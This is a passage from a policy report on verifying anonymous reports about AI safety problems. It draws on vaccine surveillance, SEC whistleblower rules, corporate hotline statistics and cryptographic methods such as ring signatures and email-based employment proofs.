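The count was misleading because so many cases had gone unreported. The 15 reports came from seven states, and none came from Minnesota, but when researchers searched that state's hospital records, they found five vaccinated infants with the condition. All five had fallen ill within two weeks of a dose. In the VAERS reports, 12 of the 15 infants had developed symptoms within a week, which also suggested a link to the vaccine. But parents and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when an illness follows quickly, so timing alone could not show that the vaccine was the cause either.

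| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| VAERS reports | 11 cases in the week after a dose, with about 15 expected by chance |
| Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider | 5.7 times the usual rate in the week after a dose (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 50) |
| Minnesota hospitals | 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, compared with 51 in New York before the vaccine |
| Study in 19 states | 21.7 times the usual odds 3 to 14 days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9) |

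The Kaiser figure for the first week was based on a single infant, which is why its interval is so wide. In July 1999 the CDC nevertheless recommended postponing vaccination until November. Waiting carried relatively little risk, because the rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. In October the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine.

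The study in 19 states had begun that May, when VAERS had only nine reports. For *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) searched hospital records for infants with the condition, whether or not anyone had blamed the vaccine, and found 429. They matched these infants with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals, and confirmed all the infants' vaccinations with the doctors who gave them. They estimated that a national programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

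The researchers did not use any of the VAERS reports as proof in this calculation. If a few had been hoaxes, the researchers would have had less reason to start the study, but its result would have been the same. An open channel can therefore tolerate many false reports if a report only prompts a check against data that its author could not have influenced. The checks still cost money, so too many false reports can waste resources or delay more important checks. This safeguard also fails when people act on raw reports before anyone has checked them, which real-time publication makes easier.

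### What could serve as independent data for AI

Vaccine researchers could check the RotaShield reports because hospitals record bowel obstructions regardless of their suspected cause, and doctors separately record vaccinations. Checking reports about AI in the same way would require records of harms, kept whether or not anyone blames AI, and records of which system people were using at the time.

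Suppose an open channel receives 15 reports that the new version of a company's coding agent deletes customers' files. Backup services record when customers restore lost files, whatever the cause. Researchers could take several hundred of these losses, match each with four similar accounts that had lost nothing, and check which version of the agent, if any, each account had been running the day before the loss. If the new version was much more common in the accounts that lost files than in the matched accounts, that would be strong evidence that it was deleting files, even if some of the original 15 reports were false.

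The AI company would hold many of the usage records, so researchers might need a legal right to see them. Large customers could provide some independent data, as Kaiser did, if they use models from several companies and keep their own logs. Researchers could use public databases of AI incidents to find suspected problems to test, but they could not tell from these databases which system is more dangerous without figures on use.

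Harms to people who use chatbots would be harder to study. Hospital records could identify people who had harmed themselves, for example, but linking those records to private conversations would require consent or strict legal safeguards. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, so researchers would have to compare them with people who were equally unwell beforehand.

The stopped safety test is a single event, so there is no rate to compare. The office could instead look for records that the manager does not control. If the company rents its computers, for instance, the cloud provider's bills might show whether testing continued after the fourth day. The most direct way to check the employee's judgement that the release was dangerous would be for an outside team to run the missing ten days of tests.

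## Securities tips and corporate hotlines

NASA offers pilots a waiver in return for their reports, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, offers money. Between 2011 and September 2024, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people who had reported violations. It lets tipsters stay anonymous until it pays them. Company hotlines rarely offer rewards, but they receive millions of reports a year, and companies track how many are confirmed by an investigation.

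### How an anonymous tipster gets paid

A tipster who wants both anonymity and an award needs a lawyer. The procedure comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024):

1. The tipster fills in the SEC's form, declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, and gives the signed form to the lawyer.
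2. The lawyer checks the tipster's identity, reads the form, and certifies that it is true and complete as far as the lawyer knows.
3. The lawyer submits the information without the tipster's name and keeps the signed original.
4. If the SEC suspects a deliberate lie, it can demand the original, and the lawyer has seven days to hand it over. The tipster agrees to this in advance and cannot withdraw the agreement.
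5. If the SEC wins a case with penalties of more than $1 million, it publishes a notice. The tipster then has 90 days to claim an award, and must give their name on the claim. The SEC verifies it before paying.

Until the last step, the lawyer knows the tipster's name but keeps it from the SEC. Once the SEC learns the name, it also keeps it secret, with some exceptions listed by FindLaw, a legal reference site. For example, the SEC may have to reveal the name to a defendant in court, and it can share the name with prosecutors and other regulators.

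The SEC awards a tipster between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. If it collects $4 million, the tipster gets between $400,000 and $1.2 million, and usually the higher figure, because the SEC presumes the maximum for smaller awards unless something counts against the claimant. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators a great deal of time but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money. Annual totals vary widely. The SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and $60 million to 48 people in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in 2026.

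The tip must also be "original information". Under the eCFR's *Other definitions*, it has to come from the tipster's own knowledge or analysis, be new to the SEC, and not come solely from news stories or court hearings. Analysis of public documents qualifies if it reveals something not generally known. To earn an award for starting an investigation, the tip must be specific, credible and timely enough to make SEC staff open one.

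### What deters a false tip

When the SEC (2010) proposed these rules, it presented the perjury declaration and the lawyer's identity check as ways to deter false submissions. They work best together, because the threat of a perjury charge does little to deter someone nobody can find. Justice Kennedy raised this objection to anonymous callers. The lawyer holds a signed form and must surrender it on request, so the SEC can identify a suspected liar without learning the names of honest tipsters.

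A lawyer is better able to check who the tipster is than whether the tip is true. Lawyers can compare a client's face with a passport, but they usually can't inspect the company's accounts. How lawyers are paid may matter more, because a lawyer who earns a fee only if the client wins an award has good reason to turn away a weak case.

Paying only for successful tips removes most of the financial reward for lying, since an invented fraud is unlikely to lead to a $1 million penalty. It does less to discourage tips that are unlikely to succeed. A one in 10,000 chance of a $1 million award is worth $100 on average, which might justify spending an hour on a form. Having to find a lawyer and risk prosecution makes such tips less attractive.

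Requiring tipsters to identify themselves before they are paid helps the SEC deny awards to ineligible people, such as close relatives of its employees. It cannot deter someone who only wants to make trouble for a company, because that person never has to claim an award. The originality rules screen out copied tips, many of which may be true.

All these conditions apply to people who want an award. Others can send a tip without the perjury declaration, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is still a crime.

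### Two people and 33,000 tips

The SEC's published totals include a very large number of tips from just two senders. The table combines figures from the SEC's 2025 report and its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
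| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The total rose by 36 per cent in 2024, while tips from everyone else fell slightly. In 2025 the total rose by only 8 per cent, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. In both years, the total was a misleading measure of the public's willingness to report.

The flood of tips may have distorted other figures too. In 2024, the SEC received more tips from South Carolina than from any other state, including California and Texas, which have several times as many people. One very prolific sender there would be enough to explain this.

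The SEC does not say whether any of these tips were true. A separate office of lawyers, accountants and market specialists reviews every tip. At ten minutes each, just sorting 12,000 tips would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one employee's time.

The SEC could tell that the tips came from two people and exclude those tips from its count. If the pair had posed as thousands of unrelated strangers, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*, the SEC might have reported a surge in public concern. Requiring a lawyer to vouch for each anonymous author makes such an attack much harder, because one person would have to deceive many lawyers or find some willing to lie.

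The SEC's strongest sanction against people who waste its time is a permanent bar, which it introduced in December 2020. Under the eCFR's *Eligibility and forms*, the SEC can bar anyone who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case, or who knowingly lies to the SEC. For the first three frivolous claims, staff must warn the claimant and allow 30 days to withdraw. In September 2021, the SEC barred two people who had filed hundreds of frivolous claims and ignored repeated warnings, the law firm Orrick (2021) reported. The SEC barred one person in fiscal 2024 and five in 2025.

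The bar protects the staff who decide on awards but does little for those who sort tips. The SEC can impose it only while considering someone's claim for an award, and the stated consequence is that it will refuse that person's other claims. The SEC therefore cannot bar someone who sends 12,000 tips and never claims an award, and a person already barred from awards can keep sending tips.

Staff could read a random sample of a prolific sender's tips instead of ignoring them all, which would risk missing a true one. If they read 300 of the 12,000 and found nothing useful, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were useful. This would take 50 hours instead of 2,000. More than 100 of the unread tips could still be useful, so the office might also search them for names that appear in other people's reports.

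### Rivals, short sellers and people who wait

The SEC accepts tips from a company's employees and from outsiders, including competitors and investors. Some of these outsiders stand to gain from an investigation whatever it finds. A competitor benefits if the company has to spend months answering questions. A *short seller* borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, so bad news about the company is profitable even if it later turns out to be false. A secret tip usually won't move the share price by itself, so the short seller has a reason to publish the accusation too.

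Outsiders made up about 38 per cent of the people who received SEC awards in fiscal 2024, or around 18 of 47. The SEC counts short sellers and competitors together with defrauded investors in this group. The awards show that outsiders can be right, but the figure covers only people whose information contributed to a successful case, so it doesn't measure how often self-interested outsiders send tips that are wrong.

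The awards show that an outsider can be useful without being trusted. Ten of the 47 rested at least partly on the tipster's own analysis, which the SEC's staff can check by repeating it. In one case, a group's analysis led the SEC to open an investigation, and another whistleblower then supplied facts that weren't public and helped increase the penalty. If a short seller shows that a company's reported sales exceed what its factories can produce, the staff can do the arithmetic themselves. A tipster's motive matters more when the tip depends on a conversation that only the tipster heard.

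A self-interested person also has more reason to look for wrongdoing and report it. Suppose a rival would report 80 per cent of a company's real violations and make accusations in 40 per cent of the cases where nothing was wrong. A disinterested observer might report 20 per cent of the real violations and make accusations in 2 per cent of the innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is 2 for the rival's report and 10 for the observer's, so the rival deserves less trust at first. But an office that ignored rivals would lose the source that reports four times as many real violations. It does better to listen to both and demand more evidence from the rival.

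Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty gives them a reason to delay reporting, because a fraud that runs longer may lead to a larger penalty and therefore a larger award. The SEC counters this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, which it did three times in fiscal 2024 and eight times in 2025. It also cut four awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The SEC still used the information in these cases.

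### Could an AI office copy these rules?

The employee who saw a manager stop a safety test early would probably not receive an award from the SEC. An award requires a violation of securities law and a penalty of more than $1 million. Releasing a model the employee considers dangerous is not in itself a securities violation, but the employee might qualify if the company had misled investors about the test.

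A new law could impose fines for unsafe releases and give whistleblowers a share, but they would be paid only after the government won its case, perhaps years later, whereas the main purpose of a concern report is to prevent harm. Paying for successful prosecutions would also favour reports of incidents, which investigators can prove, over warnings that nobody can yet prove right or wrong.

The SEC's exclusions would need changing too. Compliance officers and internal auditors usually cannot earn awards for reporting what they learn in their jobs, partly because companies rely on them to deal with problems internally. A similar rule for AI could exclude safety testers, who are often the first to learn of a problem. The SEC lifts the exclusion 120 days after the person has told senior managers or certain other company officials, but by then a model could have been on the market for months.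 The SEC also waives the exclusion immediately when disclosure is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, and an AI version of this exception would have to cover injuries to other people as well.

The lawyer's role would be easier for an AI office to adopt. The SEC requires lawyers to verify only their client's identity, but a lawyer could also check the employee's contract and certify that the client works on the company's testing team. The office would then know that the employee was in a position to know about the testing, without learning the employee's name. Because only eight people worked on the test, the certificate could still reveal a good deal about the employee's identity if the company saw it, so the office would have to keep it confidential. Somebody would also have to pay the lawyer, since there would be no prospect of an award to share.

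### What company hotlines record

The largest collection of hotline data belongs to NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and has a commercial interest in making them look effective. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous, down from 65 per cent in 2009. A second vendor, Safecall (2026), found a similar share of anonymous reports, 56 per cent, across all its cases.

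NAVEX's median anonymity rate gives a small firm the same weight as a multinational. NAVEX also publishes the share of anonymous reports for each type of allegation. Weighting these shares by how common each type is suggests that only about 28 per cent of all reports were anonymous. Large employers, which tend to have lower anonymity rates, account for much of the total.

The *substantiation rate* is the share of closed reports that an investigation found to be at least partly correct. In the median organisation it was 34 per cent for anonymous reports and 50 per cent for named ones. The anonymous rate has stayed at 33 or 34 per cent since 2022.

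Anonymous and named reporters report different problems, which is one reason not to conclude that anonymous reporters are less honest. Only 8 per cent of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 74 per cent of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, which is often harder to prove, 40 per cent were anonymous and investigators substantiated 32 per cent. Even if anonymous and named reports on each subject were equally likely to be substantiated, these differences would put anonymous reports about 5 percentage points behind overall. This estimate is only a rough guide to the 16-point gap, because it pools all the reports, while the gap compares medians.

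The way a report arrives also matters, as NAVEX's medians for 2025 show.

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |

Reports made in person were the most likely to be substantiated. But web reports were substantiated more often than telephone reports even though far more of them were anonymous, so anonymity cannot be the only thing affecting these rates.

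### True reports that investigators cannot confirm

Many anonymous authors never come back to answer questions. In the median organisation, 31 per cent logged in again at least once in 2025, up from 26 per cent the year before. A true report may then fail simply because nobody supplied a missing date or the name of a witness. How this affects the substantiation rate depends on how investigators label the case. NAVEX leaves out cases closed for "insufficient information" and divides the substantiated cases by those that investigators either substantiated or rejected:

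*substantiation rate = substantiated ÷ (substantiated + unsubstantiated)*

Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, of which 50 are true. Investigators can settle 60 of them from the reports alone, and correctly find that 30 are true and 30 are false. They need more details to settle the other 40, 20 of which are true.

| What happens to the other 40 | Substantiated | Unsubstantiated | Left out | Rate |
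|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors supply the details | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| All closed as "insufficient information" | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| 12 closed as "insufficient information", 28 as unsubstantiated | 30 | 58 | 12 | 34% |
| All closed as unsubstantiated | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% |

In the last three rows, investigators miss 20 true reports. The rate falls only if they label some of the unanswered cases as unsubstantiated. The first row happens to match NAVEX's figure for named reports and the third its figure for anonymous ones, although named and anonymous authors are equally truthful in this example. NAVEX's data can't show whether this happened.

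The rate can also overstate the share of reports that are true. If only 5 of the 40 unsettled reports were true and investigators left all 40 out, the rate would still be 50 per cent, although only 35 of the 100 reports were true. Investigators may also reject a true report because they distrust unsigned ones, as some of the auditors in the experiments did. An organisation could make its figures much more informative by publishing the number of cases closed for lack of information, and separate results for anonymous authors who replied and those who didn't.

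### Do hotlines help the companies that have them?

Lawsuits and fines can be used to test internal reporting without relying on how companies label their own cases. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. JD Supra, describing an early version of the research, puts the difference at 6.9 per cent fewer pending major lawsuits over three years.

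Stubben and Welch are academics, but their data came from NAVEX Global, a hotline provider. In an article for the company (2018), they wrote that it had given them access to 1.2 million records for the early version of their study. Their result is also a correlation, and a well-run company may both encourage staff to speak and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as treating its customers fairly. Since the totals include named reports, the result can't show what anonymity contributed. It does count against the idea that many reports are a sign of a badly run company.

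A low number of reports may mean that the hotline doesn't work. For *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, sent four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. At a fifth of them, he ran into obstacles such as disconnected telephone lines and emails that bounced. Companies that regulators had recently punished, and those likely to have weak internal controls, were more likely to discourage anonymity. Most companies responded promptly once a report got through, according to ProMarket. Companies have a strong financial reason to keep a hotline working, because American prosecutors may reduce a company's fine by up to 95 per cent if it had a working hotline at the time of the alleged misconduct.

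A regulator could test AI companies' channels in the same way. It could send each channel a few questions about how to report a stopped safety test, then record whether anyone answered and whether they asked for a name.

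## Cryptographic proof that a report comes from an insider

A lawyer who certifies that a client works on a company's testing team has to learn the client's name. Cryptography can provide a similar *attestation*, evidence that a reporter has some property, without anyone learning the name. The employee who saw a manager stop a safety test could send the government office a letter with a proof that one of the company's 3,000 staff wrote it. The office could check the proof on its own computer but could not tell from it which employee wrote the letter.

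### Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers. The *private key* stays secret and the *public key* can go in a directory. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the owner of the private key signed exactly that message. Working out the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical. An ordinary signature would prove that a report came from an employee, but only by identifying that employee.

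A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "I know the private key that matches one of the public keys on this list". *zkSBOM* (2026), a paper on sharing lists of software components, gives three properties such a proof must have: an honest person can always convince the checker, a dishonest person has only a negligible chance of proving something false, and the checker learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The proof shows only that someone has a key, so a thief who has stolen an employee's key can produce it too.

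### A ring of three keys

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the *ring signature*. The paper's example is a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary signature would identify the source, while an unsigned message would give the journalist no reason to think it came from the cabinet. A ring signature shows that the message came from a member of a listed group without revealing which one.

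Suppose Ben wants to sign a message on behalf of a ring made up of himself, Ana and Chloe, who have all published public keys. Each public key is a calculation that turns one number into another. Anyone can run it forwards, but only the owner of the matching private key can run it backwards. The numbers in this simplified example have two digits, while real ones have hundreds.

1. Ben's software computes a short fingerprint of his message, in this case 40. A different message would almost certainly have a different fingerprint if the numbers were longer.
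2. The software picks a random number for each colleague, 12 for Ana and 31 for Chloe, and runs their public keys forwards. The 12 becomes 57 and the 31 becomes 8.
3. All three results must add up to a number ending in 40. Ana's and Chloe's add up to 65, so Ben's must be 75.
4. The software uses Ben's private key to run his own calculation backwards from 75, which gives 26.
5. Ben sends the message, the three public keys and the numbers 12, 26 and 31.

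The recipient runs the three public keys forwards, gets 57, 75 and 8, and sees that the total, 140, ends in 40. Someone with none of the private keys could not have completed step 4. But the recipient cannot tell from the numbers that Ben was the signer. If Ana had written the message and happened to pick 26 for Ben and 31 for Chloe, she would have needed a result of 57, and her private key would have given her 12. Any of the three could have produced this signature with equal probability.

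Simple addition is not secure in practice. Rivest and colleagues point out that, with one common type of key, a forger could sign for a ring of nine people without having any of their private keys. Their own scheme links the results through repeated encryption:

*E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v*

The *y* values are the results of running the three public keys forwards, and *⊕* combines two numbers bit by bit. *E* encrypts using the message's fingerprint as the key. The calculation starts from a random number *v* and must end at the same number, which closes the ring. Ben can work forwards from the start and backwards from the end to find the one value of *y₂* that fits. He then needs his private key, as before.

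Nobody can identify the author from the signature alone, however much computing power they have. Ana and Chloe don't have to agree to be in the ring, or even know about it. Rivest and colleagues also describe a version in which the author can prove authorship later, by generating the other members' random numbers from a secret seed and then revealing the seed. This would help an employee who needs to claim legal protection after the company retaliates. In this version, though, an attacker with enough computing power could search for the seed.

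### Who issues the keys

To use a ring signature, the employee needs a list of public keys that the office accepts as belonging to staff. AI companies have little reason to publish such a list. Many programmers who sign their code post their public keys online, but the office would still have to check that each key's owner works for the company.

A *group signature* looks similar to a ring signature to outsiders, but a manager sets up the group, gives each member a special key and can identify who made any signature. The system therefore offers no protection from the employer if the employer is the manager. If the government office is the manager, reports are confidential until the office decides to identify the signer. This preserves the threat of punishing liars, which a ring signature removes. *PLATRS* (2026), a signature design for shared databases, argues that what matters in practice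 is who can identify the author.

One way to limit this power is to divide it among several people. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) proposes a system for government complaint websites in which a minimum number of supervisors must agree before any of them can retrieve a report. The scheme also makes malicious authors traceable. However, the website asks the authority for part of the author's key just before sending the report, so the authority might be able to match the request to the report by their timing. The authority also fills the ring with randomly chosen users, so the signature shows that a registered user wrote the report but not that the author works for the accused company.

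With an *anonymous credential*, an issuer signs a certificate stating that someone works at the company. The employee later uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a valid certificate without revealing it, so even the issuer cannot tell whose it was. The employer could issue these credentials along with staff passes. A union or the government office could also issue them after checking payslips, without the employer's help. But if only people who ask for a credential get one, the issuer's records become a list of potential whistleblowers. Giving one to every employee avoids this.

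### Proofs from the company's own email

Mail servers commonly sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, which helps other servers detect forged senders. In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab and Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, built a prototype that uses these signatures to prove employment. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, describes how it works:

1. The tool generates a random grocery list.
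2. The employee sends the list from their work address to their personal one, as people often do with reminders.
3. The employee downloads the message from their personal inbox and uploads it to the tool.
4. The tool checks the company's signature and the list, then issues a credential showing that its holder has an address at the company.

The random list is essential because the signature shows only that a message passed through the company's server. Without the list, anyone who had received an email from an employee could pose as that employee.

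The employer provides this proof without knowing it, but keeps a record of the email. The tool's code is public, so a company could learn what the lists look like and search its outgoing mail for them. Trapp notes that other kinds of message would also work, and varying them would make such a search harder. The uploaded email also reveals the author's address to the server that checks it, though a zero-knowledge proof could hide the address. *zk-X509* (2026), a design for proving identity with existing digital certificates, cites the zk-email project, which verifies emails in this way.

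The Harvard project also built two alternatives. One is a browser extension that proves LinkedIn has verified the user's work email, without revealing the user's name or full email address. It also works for former employees who verified their address before leaving. The other confirms that someone is connected to the company's network, while disguising the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. But small companies often have no recognisable network addresses, and visitors to a large company may be able to use its network. Psst considers the risk of impostors fairly low and expects lawyers or journalists to catch them later.

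Using a work network or account is also risky. Roth, Güldenring and colleagues (2013), in *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms*, warn that whistleblowers often make the mistake of sending information from work computers. An employee who tried the network method would be safer using a personal phone than a company laptop, which may record everything they do.

Email proofs are also only as reliable as the mail server's key. *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* (robin, 2026) reported in December 2026 that dozens of domains were using trivially weak keys. A month earlier, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) described a cheaper way to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit keys, which some mail servers still use. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so an office could reject proofs based on anything shorter.

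Even with a longer key, the company itself can sign emails from any number of invented employees. It could use them to discredit a reporting channel by flooding it with nonsense. Changes to email could also make these proofs short-lived. *KeyForge* (2019) proposed redesigning mail signatures so that nobody could later prove leaked emails genuine. That would protect victims of hacking, but an office would have to check an employee's email soon after it was sent.

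| Method | Who issues the key or proof | Must the employer cooperate? | Who can identify the author from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring signature | Staff create their own keys | No, if staff keys are already public | Nobody |
| Group signature | The group's manager | Only if it is the manager or has to supply a staff list | The manager |
| Anonymous credential | The employer, a union or another body that checks employment | Only if it is the issuer | Nobody |
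| Email proof | The employer's mail server, automatically | No | The server that checks the email, unless the author hides the address |

### One report per person per month

An employee who can prove their position anonymously could still send thousands of reports, or pose as many different employees. A rate limit prevents this by attaching a tag to each report:

*tag = F(secret, month)*

The function *F* always gives the same tag for the same secret and month, but nobody can work out the secret from the tag. The report's author also proves, in zero knowledge, that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that the tag is correct. If the office receives the same tag twice in March, it knows that one credential produced both reports, but not whose it was, and can set the second report aside. The same employee's tag is different in April, so the office cannot link the April report to those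 from March. To allow three reports a month, the designers could include a number from 1 to 3 as another input to *F*.

With a limit of one report per person a month, a company's 3,000 staff could send at most 3,000 reports a month. Under the same limit, the two people who sent the SEC over 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024 could have sent 24 between them that year. The tags also block a simple Sybil attack, because one employee with one credential cannot produce five different tags in a month. The office should let people who report answer its questions without using up their allowance, or the limit would stop them from supplying missing details.

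The secret has to be something the employer cannot guess. A work email address is unsuitable, because an employer that saw the tag could calculate the tags for all 3,000 addresses in moments and find the one that matched.

*Linkable ring signatures* use a similar tag, often a permanent one. The recipient can then block someone who abuses the channel, and an author whose earlier warnings were sound can build a reputation. But a permanent tag also lets readers combine clues from all of an author's reports, and it lets anyone who obtains an employee's private key check which reports that employee signed. A company that issued the keys, or made its staff hand them over, could identify every author.

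A future advance in mathematics might have the same effect. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the American government's newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. But if someone learned to calculate private keys from the public keys in an old linkable ring, they could identify who wrote reports years earlier. With Rivest and colleagues' original scheme, they could forge new signatures but not identify who made old ones. *PLATRS* offers a linkable scheme based on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the newer standards.

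Some schemes also expose anyone who breaks the limit. Yu and colleagues describe *traceable* ring signatures, which identify any member who signs two different statements under the same tag. This could work for voting, but in a reporting channel it could expose an employee who only wanted to correct a date.

Bought or stolen credentials defeat all these limits. Someone with 20 employees' credentials could send 20 matching reports in a month, each with a different tag. An office might be suspicious of 20 similar anonymous letters, but the proofs would make these reports look as if they came from 20 insiders. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites research on anonymous tokens that are harder to transfer. Even these tokens would not stop a manager from persuading loyal staff to report a rival.

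### What working systems cost

*Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) provides the most complete measurements, using a system that gives social media accounts their own keys. In the test, ten servers around the world each held a part of every private key, so an attacker would have had to compromise all ten to assemble one. Users could form a ring that included people who had never signed up, because the servers could create a public key for any account. The employer was not involved, but the recipient of a report had to check that the people in the ring worked for the company.

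Their Crypto-Drop tool added these signatures to SecureDrop, which news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Collect a private key from ten servers | Under 90 seconds |
| Sign with a ring of 100 people | 0.56 seconds |
| Check that signature | 0.38 seconds |
| Submit a document without a signature | 17.5 seconds |
| Sign and submit a document | 66.5 seconds |
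| Download and decrypt an unsigned document | 27.0 seconds |
| Download, decrypt and check a signed document | 49.8 seconds |

A signature for 100 people took up 5.6 kilobytes. Both size and signing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of people, so a signature for a company of 3,000 would take up about 170 kilobytes and take about 17 seconds to produce on the same equipment. Neither would be a real obstacle for someone reporting a serious danger.

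Getting the keys without attracting attention is harder. If only one person collected a private key shortly before a signed report arrived, a dishonest server operator could guess who wrote it. Maheswaran and colleagues therefore let a user anonymously request invitations for everyone in the proposed ring, hoping that several would accept. In the example of the stopped test, all eight testers would receive an invitation to an anonymous login service, and one might mention it to the manager. If only three accepted, the operator would also know that the author was one of those three.

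A signature does not hide the author's internet connection either. Crypto-Book relies on other systems for that, such as Tor, which relays traffic through several computers. *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford, 2012) describes a system that is more resistant to tracing. All members of a group send data in every round, so an observer cannot tell whose data contains the message. A round took about 1 second with 100 users and 10 seconds with 1,000.

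Roth and colleagues designed AdLeaks to hide even the fact that someone is using a whistleblowing service. Code in online advertisements makes every visitor's browser send an encrypted blank message, and a whistleblower's browser replaces the blanks with encrypted pieces of a document. The designers left flooding and fake submissions for later work, so an office that adopted such a system would still need a way to tell insiders from impostors.

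### Proving where a document came from

The employee's letter would be much more convincing with a copy of the manager's message ending the test, but a screenshot is easy to fake. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, studied how people report private conversations on the chat platform Discord, partly through interviews with five moderators and seven users. They warn that someone can forge a conversation by copying another user's name and picture, and suggest that platforms could authenticate messages when users forward them to moderators.

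A technique called *message franking* lets a platform confirm that it delivered a reported message, even if the message was encrypted and the platform could not read it. The sender's app attaches a sealed fingerprint of the message, and the platform stamps the fingerprint without seeing the text. If the recipient reports the message, their app reveals the text and the information needed to open the seal, and the platform checks that the text matches the fingerprint it stamped. A government office would need the platform's help to make this check, and could not make it on services that don't support message franking.

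Email signatures can authenticate documents without the sender's help. If the company's server signed the manager's email, the office can verify its exact wording, no matter who supplied it. But many internal emails never leave the company and may not be signed. TLSNotary, the technology behind the LinkedIn proof, could be an alternative because it can show that a website sent particular information to a user's browser. In principle, an employee could use it to prove that an internal web page listed the test as ending on day four. However, the company might find the visit in its access logs, and the page itself could be wrong.

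### Proposals for AI companies

The tools from Harvard and Psst are meant for any industry, but the Applied Social Media Lab gives "AI safety" as an example of a report label. The tools feed into an escrow service that holds each report until others match it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblowers as one way to check whether a country or company is keeping to an agreement. It suggests that inspectors confirm who the relevant employees are by looking at publications and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their role requires, and checking whether the stated number of staff is normal for that role. The same checks could help an office detect invented people on a company's staff list.

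Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, take up the problem that Chassang and Padró i Miquel studied, that an office's response can give a reporter away. They ask how much randomness in choosing whom to audit would guarantee a given level of protection, even if the company sees every audit and knows exactly how the office chooses its targets. Their standard limits the effect of any one report:

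*chance of an audit pattern with the report − chance of the same pattern without it ≤ δ*

They prove that seeing the audits can then raise the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed the report by at most δ/2. If the company starts with a 50 per cent chance of being right and δ is 0.1, that chance can rise to at most 55 per cent. With the rates of 50 and 5 per cent in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, δ is 0.45, and the chance could rise to up to 72.5 per cent.

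The simplest way to meet the standard is to follow the reports sometimes and otherwise choose a company at random. Richter and Kusner show that this is hardly better than always choosing at random. With ten companies and a δ of 0.1, the office would audit the most-reported company at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. They instead propose adding random noise to a running count of reports, which works much better when one company has far more reports than the rest.

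The stopped test might produce only one report. Under any method that meets the standard with a δ of 0.1, that report could raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. The employee would be well protected, but the office usually wouldn't visibly act on the warning. It could still look for evidence in ways the company wouldn't notice, such as asking a former employee.

### From 3,000 suspects to six

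A ring of 3,000 staff hides the author among all 3,000 only if the contents of the letter don't narrow the list of suspects. If the letter describes a project with a team of 40, the company can ignore everyone else. If it also quotes a remark from a meeting that six of them attended, the anonymity set falls to six. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues guarantee anonymity only for people whose messages don't give them away.

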